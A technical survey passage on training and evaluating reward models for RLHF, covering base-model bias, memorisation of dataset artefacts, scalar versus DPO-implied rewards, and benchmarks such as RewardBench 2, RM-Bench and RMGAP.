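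A second test adapts the formula for the DPO-implied reward. If Gemma is the reference policy and Llama the trained one, the log-ratio of their probabilities is, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can have enormous log-ratios, so the team weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

score(y) = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

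Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A token whose probability goes from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ has a log-ratio of 13.8 but a score of only 0.000007, while one that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.44. To validate the measure, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten authority words, which then got the highest scores.

Among the more than 85,000 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" ranked first for the "greatest thing" prompt and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting marker. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger base model from the same family is unlikely to remove the lean.

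The ten public reward models came from five developers who used different data and methods. To isolate the base model's effect and measure how much preference data reduces it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork v0.2 dataset, and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection, Unified-Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

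With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model moved the other way, scoring "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The amount of data affected the gap, but its source had little effect. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 pairs.

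These experiments probably measure the base model's influence where it is strongest, because "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer and few preference pairs are likely to resemble it. The labels should have more influence on a question that resembles thousands of pairs. One-word answers are also a narrow test, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers several tokens long.

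Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, but the exact solution to the RLHF objective indicates what to expect. For two answers to the same prompt it gives

log( π(Freedom) / π(Love) ) = log( π₀(Freedom) / π₀(Love) ) + ( r(Freedom) − r(Love) ) / β

If the policy and the reward model both start from Llama, the reference model and the reward are both biased towards "Freedom". The KL penalty cannot correct this bias because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that shares it.

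### What a reward model memorises from its dataset

More preference data weakens the influence of the base model, but a reward model can also learn accidents of the dataset that have little to do with quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such accidents by estimating how much a model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They use a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

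memorisation = average P(correct choice) when the pair is in the training data − average P(correct choice) when it is not

Suppose reward models trained on a pair give the chosen response a 95% chance of winning, and models not trained on it give 40%. Memorisation of that pair is the difference, 0.55. If the figures are 95% and 90%, memorisation is only 0.05, because training on the other pairs is almost enough to predict this preference.

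To estimate both averages, the team drew 25 subsets of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 and missing from five. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on each subset. They kept each user's comparisons together, so that no model was tested on choices by a user whose other choices it had trained on. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave estimates that correlated strongly with those from the 1B model.

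Verhoeven and colleagues then described each pair by 84 automatically annotated features and by metadata, such as which language model wrote each response. A small neural network that predicted memorisation from these descriptions explained 39% of the variance in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

The study used three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers chose three passes to study memorisation, so a developer who stops after one should see less memorisation.

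The study found that reward models memorised obvious cases more than close calls. Ideally, they would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only the close calls. PRISM users rated responses from 1 to 100, and the reward models did better on training pairs whose ratings were further apart. On held-out pairs, the rating gap made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss is the cause. This loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses' scores widens, even when the model already ranks them correctly. For example, widening the gap from 1 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.05. Widening it is safest for pairs where the preference is clear.

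But the PRISM result could have a simpler explanation. The team put the users' rating gap into the training loss, so the models had direct information about the gap for the training pairs but not for other pairs. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, which has no such ratings. But there the team had to estimate strength of preference from cases in which several users saw the same prompt, and only about 2% of conversations start from a prompt that the researchers supplied. The finding seems plausible, but neither dataset provides a clean test of it.

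In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models never received the names, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models' average scores for the 21 models closely followed the users' ratings. When a usually unpopular model had written the better response, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. Judging by style works well enough within PRISM because popular models usually write the better answer, but that is no reason to trust the scores for a new policy that has copied a popular model's style without its quality.

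One language model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so reward models could not use this shortcut there. But they did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or the topics they discussed. Almost all the users with less education had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of data collection.

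This conclusion is less certain than the one about model identity. Nearly everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education, so the data cannot separate the effect of the wave from the effect of education. These users may want different things from a chatbot. If so, the reward models failed to generalise to a real group of people, which is a worse problem for a developer than an artefact of the wave.

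The reward models did well on held-out pairs when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, or when it complied with the request. They did badly when the chosen response was brief or a refusal, unless they had trained on that pair. They had apparently memorised these exceptions without learning when brevity or refusal is appropriate. Verhoeven and colleagues also applied Movva and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder method to the same question. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs had brief chosen responses, some only a single word.

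These results are all associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair was missing from only five training runs. They still help explain why a reward model can reach respectable accuracy on its own dataset by following rules that few annotators would endorse.

### Scalar and DPO-implied rewards

The form of the reward model also affects what it learns. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, their initial results suggested that DPO policies generalise about as well as PPO policies, but they called for a more comprehensive study.

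*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared scalar and DPO-implied rewards directly, training each on one of three datasets and testing it on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scalar model was more accurate than the implied reward in 52% of experiments, about chance. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implied reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

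The difference also appeared in policies trained with each kind of reward. In iterative DPO, a policy writes new responses, a reward model picks the better ones, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. A Gemma 2B policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval started at 10.1%. Two rounds raised it to 13.9% when a scalar model picked the responses, but only to 11.1% when the implied reward was used.

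A DPO policy both generates responses and scores them, whereas a scalar reward model only scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that this difference need not make the policy's implied reward less accurate on tasks where a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce. The implied reward depends on how far a response's probability has moved from the reference, not on the probability itself. It can therefore score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.8 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 3,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need hundreds of millions of attempts to produce one.

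The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implied reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model. The model behind the implied reward did not produce a single valid route when asked to generate them.

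**Words against meanings.** Their own explanation concerns what a training step changes. Suppose every response is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed. A language model stores a vector U for each token, and the log-probability of token v after prompt x is U(v) · h(x), minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Here h(x) is the hidden state for the prompt. The gap between the implied rewards of two tokens a and b is therefore

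β · ( U(a) − U(b) ) · h(x) − the value of the same expression before training

Training on "Yes" as chosen and "No" as rejected changes only U(Yes) and U(No). The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same however long training lasts, so their implied rewards remain equal. Accuracy on unseen tokens is therefore exactly 50% if a tie counts as half correct.

A scalar model computes r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the hidden state for the prompt and response together and u is a single vector of weights. One training step on a pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ by

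η · g · h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) )

where η is the step size and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. If the base model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises as well. Under the same assumptions, both types fit the training data perfectly, yet only the scalar model can generalise to unseen tokens. Among all the weights that fit, it approaches the direction that separates chosen from rejected hidden states by the widest margin.

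With longer responses, the implied reward can move in the wrong direction. Words that are likely at the same point in a sentence compete for probability, so making one more likely can make its synonym less likely. The researchers demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, marked as chosen, and four disagreeing ones, marked as rejected. Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models remained perfect, but the implied rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so far below 50% that training must have reversed the ranking.

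The assumptions of single tokens and fixed hidden states are unrealistic, but the researchers also ran full training on six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a set of maths problems.

| Training data | Test | Scalar | DPO-implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
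| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar model does better than the implied reward when the wording changes but the task remains similar. When the models are trained on chat and tested on maths and code, the scalar model scores almost ten points lower. The theory does not predict such a large advantage for the implied reward, and the researchers do not explain it. The earlier study may have found the scalar model ahead almost everywhere because it tested mainly on other datasets of chat and summaries.

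The two studies' results also differ on held-out chat data. The earlier study found no consistent difference between the two types, while the later one found a gap of more than ten points. The earlier study used different learning rates and numbers of passes for each type, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The paraphrase result is better evidence for the mechanism than any single accuracy figure in the table.

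Generative reward models that score a response by the probability they assign to "Yes" behaved like the scalar models, so the weakness is specific to scoring a response by the probability of its own words.

### Protecting the hidden states

If a scalar model generalises through its hidden states, training should avoid damaging them. Its new output layer usually starts with random weights, however. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, draw on earlier theory that such a layer distorts the pretrained features while the network adapts to it. Their remedy is the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which keeps the original word-predicting layer next to the new one and trains both on the same hidden states:

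total loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

The coefficient α sets how strongly the extra loss pushes the hidden states to remain useful for producing text. Yang and colleagues derive this loss from a setup in which the reward model trains against a policy that tries to maximise the reward model's score under a KL penalty. The policy's problem has the exact solution already given for RLHF. Substituting that solution leaves, under some assumptions, the ordinary reward loss plus the DPO loss and a term that raises the probability of the chosen responses. Adding only the last term worked best and most reliably, and that term is also the simplest to compute.

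The team trained reward models from Gemma 2B on either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. They tested the models on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two datasets not used in training: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Pairs | Method | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
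|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Base model frozen, only output layer trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Standard training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

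With 400,000 pairs, GRM gains only 1.1 points on the held-out data but 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would miss most of the benefit. GRM with 40,000 pairs beats standard training with 400,000 on both unfamiliar datasets, though not on the held-out data. The frozen model does worst, so the base model's hidden states need to change for the task, but not too freely.

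The drawback is that GRM may also preserve the base model's values. Christian and colleagues included Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs in their token search and found a striking gap between agency and communion even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, several times as many as had reduced the difference in their own models. They point out that these GRMs differed from their models in more than the regulariser, so the comparison cannot show that the regulariser caused the gap to persist. Still, we would expect this result if a loss that protects hidden states also protects whatever those states encode.

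### Curating millions of pairs

Developers can also improve the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million went through a two-stage curation process. People supplied careful judgements, and language models extended them, under human guidance, to more pairs than people could have labelled. The team used the data to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

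The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. The largest of the eight models ranked first among open reward models on every benchmark. The developers report that their curated mixture also outperformed all existing preference mixtures, and that experiments varying the data and the curation method showed that both helped. These are the developers' own evaluations, but a gain that offsets a forty-fold difference in size is hard to attribute to anything except the data and how the team selected it.

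High benchmark scores do not show which values a reward model has. The ten models in the token search all ranked high on RewardBench but still differed systematically by base model. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* series was trained on 26 million curated pairs, about 250 times as many as Christian and colleagues used in their largest run. That might be enough to overcome the base model's bias on many questions, but their study did not include any model from the series. Curation by language models could also introduce unstated criteria, since these models apply their own interpretation of what the human labellers wanted.

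### Choosing a base, a form and a dataset

A developer can compare candidate base models before paying for any labels. One pass through a language model gives the probabilities of all tokens after a prompt, so checking each candidate's one-word answers to questions about values that matter for the product takes little compute. For longer responses, the developer can train reward models from two different bases on the same pairs and read the responses that they rank differently. The labels evidently did not determine how those responses should be ranked, so they are good candidates for further annotation. Using different model families for the policy and the reward model may keep the same bias from entering the objective twice, although none of these studies tested this.

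For general chat, a scalar model is the safer choice, because a policy will express familiar content in wording that the training pairs do not contain. A team that has trained a policy with DPO already has the implied reward, but to score new responses it should probably still train a scalar model on the same pairs. When the pairs come from chat and the application is maths or code, the evidence favours testing both kinds of model. GRM's regulariser is most attractive with tens of thousands of pairs, and a token search after training would show whether the base model's lean remains.

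The source of the responses matters as much as the number of pairs. If most pairs contain one response from a strong language model and one from a weak one, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model. Drawing both responses from the same model removes this shortcut but makes the comparisons less varied. A random split into training and test sets will not reveal the shortcut, because the same language models and annotators appear in both. It is better to hold out all the responses of at least one language model and all the labels of some annotators, because the policy's style and most of its users will also be new to the reward model.

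## Testing on new tasks and other preferences

### What a held-out accuracy leaves open

Even a test that holds out some language models and annotators can miss a spurious feature that goes with winning throughout the dataset.

Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of a dataset's pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will be right on 80% of held-out pairs. Suppose another model scores answers on substance, regardless of length, and is also right 80% of the time. On pairs in which the better answer is shorter, the first model is always wrong, while the second is still right 80% of the time. A developer who looks only at average accuracy will miss this difference.

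Noisy labels make the average even harder to interpret. When annotators disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, a reward model with 70% accuracy could be close to the highest accuracy the labels allow, or it could be using a shortcut that works about as well. Public benchmarks avoid some of this noise by choosing pairs in which a definite check, such as a unit test for code, shows that one response is better.

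### New tasks: RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The first benchmark for reward models in RLHF was *RewardBench* (2024). It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Some pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and others test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not been released before, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. The last column below shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that had the best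 average in the paper, 84.1%. Newer models may have beaten it.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong responses contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Wrong responses break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong responses reach an incorrect answer | 77.6 |
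| Safety | 450 | Wrong responses comply when they should not | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are right, others are wrong | 81.2 |

Scores on the new benchmark are about 20 points lower on average than on the old one, but some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above all three wrong ones. A model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.9³ = 0.73).

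The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but a policy would gain 2.0 by switching from "green" to "red" and only 0.5 by switching from "brown" to "green". Training would mostly teach the policy to say "red". The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

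The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Ties, which has fewer prompts, counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. This can change which model comes out ahead. Averaged over all six domains, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scores 0.7 points lower than a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B. Without Ties, Claude scores 3.4 points higher. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains for developing its method, so its results are not comparable with those on the full benchmark, although both are called RewardBench 2 results.

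For most purposes, the domain scores are more useful than the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths, well above the best scalar model, but only 80.5% on Focus. The effect of training data also varied by domain. Reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the Skywork preference data did better on Focus and Safety, while those trained on data from Tulu, an open family of language models, did better on Factuality.

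Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did, in a test on 977 prompts answered by eight language models. The effect was slight, but a benchmark whose responses all came from one model family would favour reward models from that family.

### Misleading style: RM-Bench

Many benchmarks pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can succeed on them by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using GPT-4o to write most of both the right and the wrong responses. It then varies the style of each response separately from its correctness.

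One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The rewards come from a scalar model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct sentence, which mentions superposition | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead, which is wrong | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

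The error lowers the reward by 0.01, and the extra clause raises it by 0.19. The model scores the correct sentence just above the short wrong one but well below the long wrong one.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with right and wrong answers written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the normal setting, both answers have the same style, as with the two short sentences about the cat. In the hard setting, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, as when the short correct sentence is compared with the long wrong one. In the easy setting, the right answer has the more elaborate style, as when a detailed correct explanation is compared with the short wrong sentence.

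Yu and colleagues report the following for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model that did better on RM-Bench than on RABench:

| Setting | Accuracy | Right rankings per wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.3% | 8.3 |
| Normal | 75.8% | 3.1 |
| Hard | 52.6% | 1.1 |

The normal score shows that the model can tell right from wrong, even though its hard score is near 50%. As the last column shows, the odds of a correct ranking are 2.7 times as high as in the normal setting when style favours the right answer, and 2.8 times lower when it favours the wrong one. Correctness alone gives odds of 3.1 to 1, so style influences this model nearly as much as correctness does, which the overall score of 72.6% does not show.

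A reward model can also be biased towards plainer answers. This seems to be why SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. A developer should therefore look at the gap between the easy and hard scores as well as the hard score itself.

RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a generative reward model that reasons before it judges, scored 76.7% in the hard setting. The original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored only 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code in the same setting. On such comparisons, its reward would push a policy towards the elaborate wrong answer about 70% of the time.

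RM-Bench does not separate style and substance perfectly. In the chat domain, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, so even the normal setting somewhat favours models that reject long answers. The chat domain also has only 129 prompts.

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO-implied rewards with scalar models trained on the same data, and the implied rewards scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on all four datasets they tried. This may not contradict the advice to prefer scalar models for chat, because RM-Bench gives half the weight to maths and code, where implied rewards trained on UltraFeedback also did better. Without the reference model's probabilities, the implied rewards scored lower than the scalar models on every dataset, so a developer who tests an implied reward needs to keep the reference model.

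### Shortcuts inside the benchmarks

Correct answers in a benchmark can also correlate with surface features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such features. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method runs every program on the data and keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label. It then repeats the test on a separate part of the data and discards patterns that fail to replicate.

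When the researchers applied these steps to RewardBench 2, they also found interpretable spurious correlations, but they did not test whether any reward model uses them. They did run such a test on ordinary text classifiers, by editing a pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning and checking whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, a BERT classifier relied on nine and a RoBERTa classifier on six. Classifiers of film reviews relied on none of the patterns found in their data. The correlations in RewardBench 2 therefore make a high score weaker evidence than it seems, though they don't show that the leading reward models got their scores by using them.

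Errors made deliberately for a benchmark can be easier to detect than ones that occur naturally. Malik and colleagues got some of their factually wrong responses by telling a language model to make subtle mistakes, and took others from ordinary model output. Reward models were worse at detecting the ordinary mistakes. Those are the kind a policy will make, so the factuality score probably overstates how well a reward model will catch a policy's mistakes.

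Developers can also tune their models to a well-known benchmark. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were closely related among reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, but less closely among public models. They suspect some public models had become fitted to the original RewardBench.

### Other preferences: RMGAP

RMGAP varies the criterion while keeping the responses the same, unlike RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The best reward model scores 69.97% on pairs, and what that score means depends on how RMGAP was constructed.

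Zhou and Li derived 1,097 tasks from 5,551 prompts in existing datasets of chat, writing, reasoning and safety questions. They described style on five dimensions, each with five levels. Conciseness, for example, runs from terse to verbose. For every task, they chose four style profiles that differ from one another by at least eight levels in total across the five dimensions. In the armed robbery task, the formal legal definition and the chatty explanation for teenagers differ by 17 levels. One of seven language models then wrote a response for each profile.

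A language model then tailored a prompt to each response. Each prompt describes a situation and should not name the style outright. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so a task has four responses and twelve prompts. For maths and code, the team checked that every response was correct, so that the responses differ only in style.

A fixed preference for long or formal answers, however strong, cannot raise a reward model's score on RMGAP, because each of the four responses is the right choice for one of the four tailored prompts. If a model always ranks the responses in the same order, for example by length, then for any two responses A and B it will be right when the prompt calls for A and wrong when it calls for B, or the reverse. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore exactly 50%, and it picks the best of four exactly 25% of the time.

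The third metric, ranking consistency, is the share of cases in which a prompt and its two paraphrases all produce the same ranking of the four responses. A reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, while one that ranked at random would score 0.2%. High consistency is therefore useful only if accuracy is also high. For example, the two DPO-implied rewards kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the best scalar model, but were little better than guessing on pairs.

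| Model and method | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four responses at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "YES" to whether a response is good | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each response from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

A general language model with 235 billion parameters scored highest at picking from four responses, with 49.27%. The best trained reward model, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.16%. The two are equally accurate in practice, but the large model changed its ranking far more often when the prompt was reworded. The scalar model's reward would therefore be much steadier in reinforcement learning, where the wording of prompts varies widely.

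The rating method's low scores need a different explanation, because a model that gives whole-number ratings produces many ties, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. Qwen2.5-7B got only 43.77% of pairs right when it rated responses from 1 to 10, which is worse than guessing. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties, so the same judge could score much better there. Comparisons of generative judges across benchmarks therefore depend on how each benchmark scores ties.

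The ranking of models also differs between benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the Qwen-based version by 84.1% to 78.4%. On RMGAP, the Qwen-based version leads by 49.16% to 46.62% when picking the best of four responses. The difference is modest, but a developer whose product must serve varied requests would choose a different model depending on the benchmark.

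RMGAP states the preferences in its prompts, so a reward model can pick the right answer without having learned anything about how human preferences vary. For example, a request for a "precise, objective definition" of armed robbery is enough to identify the formal answer. The benchmark may therefore mostly test whether reward models follow instructions.

The objection is largely right, but the results are just as worrying. A reward model that scores low on RMGAP, where users describe what they need, can hardly do better when they don't. A high score, though, would be only weak evidence that the model serves users who never mention what they want.

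Current reward models are weak at judging whether responses follow instructions. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain of RewardBench 2 for most of the leading models. The Qwen-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 50.0% in that domain, close to its 49.16% on RMGAP, but the Llama-based version scored 66.3% and 46.62% respectively. Checking an explicit rule and working out what sort of answer suits a situation seem to be partly different skills.

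Language models did most of the writing and checking for the benchmark. One of the two reviewing models was DeepSeek-V3.2, which Zhou and Li also tested, so the benchmark may slightly favour it. Human scores on the same items would show how much of the gap between 70% and 100% reflects debatable answers. Until someone collects them, comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

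### Do benchmark scores predict a good policy?

A reward model is useful only for choosing among a policy's responses or training the policy. The first use is called best-of-N, where the policy writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward.

Benchmark scores are good predictors of how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

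The team also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, then measured the resulting policies on nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before PPO. The table shows five of the reward models. Its best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward model's base and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
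| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork and Tulu data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data, high learning rate and three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking responses, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Training with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.1 points. If we leave out the three worst reward models, which the team deliberately trained on flipped labels, the published scores of the other 14 have a correlation of about −0.7 with the quality of the trained policies.

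Malik and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. Nine reward models from the Tulu family, trained on prompts like those used for PPO, produced about equally good policies. The policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced much worse policies, even though both Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored in between.

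This is evidence against using different model families for the policy and the reward model to avoid doubling a bias. The nine tasks measured ability and not values, so the bias might still have shrunk, but the loss of ability was large. The experiment tested only one policy, with 8 billion parameters, and repeating it on a larger one would be useful.

The same 17 reward models show the same pattern on RM-Bench, RewardBench and PPE as on RewardBench 2. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, which has 18,593 prompts and uses both human votes and questions with checkable answers. That paper had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top models. Running several accuracy benchmarks doesn't help much, since their scores on the 17 models correlate with one another at 0.89 or more. The flipped-label models inflate these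 correlations because they score badly on all the benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about RM-Bench. They found a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the result is not significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.07). They also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, which left some room to choose measures that favoured RM-Bench. A narrower finding seems more useful. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies that depended less on style in a separate evaluation. Four models are too few to settle this either, but a test of one specific weakness is more likely to predict that weakness in the policy than to predict general ability.

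Accuracy may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses also affects RLHF. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly but scores them almost the same gives the policy little to learn from.

For RMGAP, nobody has yet shown a link with trained policies. Zhou and Li leave that to future work.

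### A test plan

A developer can start by testing the reward model on the preference pairs they already have, which takes little work because it needs no new labels. If the reward model does much worse on pairs from held-out language models and annotators than on a random split, it has learned something specific to the sources of its training data. It also fails if it does no better than a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response.

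Public benchmarks are most useful for rejecting weak reward models. In the experiments with Tulu, reward models that scored between 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2 produced equally good policies when lineage and prompts matched, while one that scored 42% produced a clearly worse policy. The exact threshold will vary, but a model that scores close to 25% in a domain the product depends on should be rejected. A lead of a few points is no reason to choose one model over another, because sampling error alone is about four points in a domain with 160 prompts.

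The style test should use the product's own prompts. For each of 200 prompts, the developer needs a right and a wrong answer, each in a short and an elaborate version. The wrong answers should be real mistakes by the current policy where possible. With 200 prompts, an accuracy below about 57% on the hard comparisons is indistinguishable from guessing and counts as a failure, whatever the average. A large gap between easy and hard comparisons is also a failure if the policy will have room to change its style during training. A pass applies only to the styles tested and does not show that the bias is gone.

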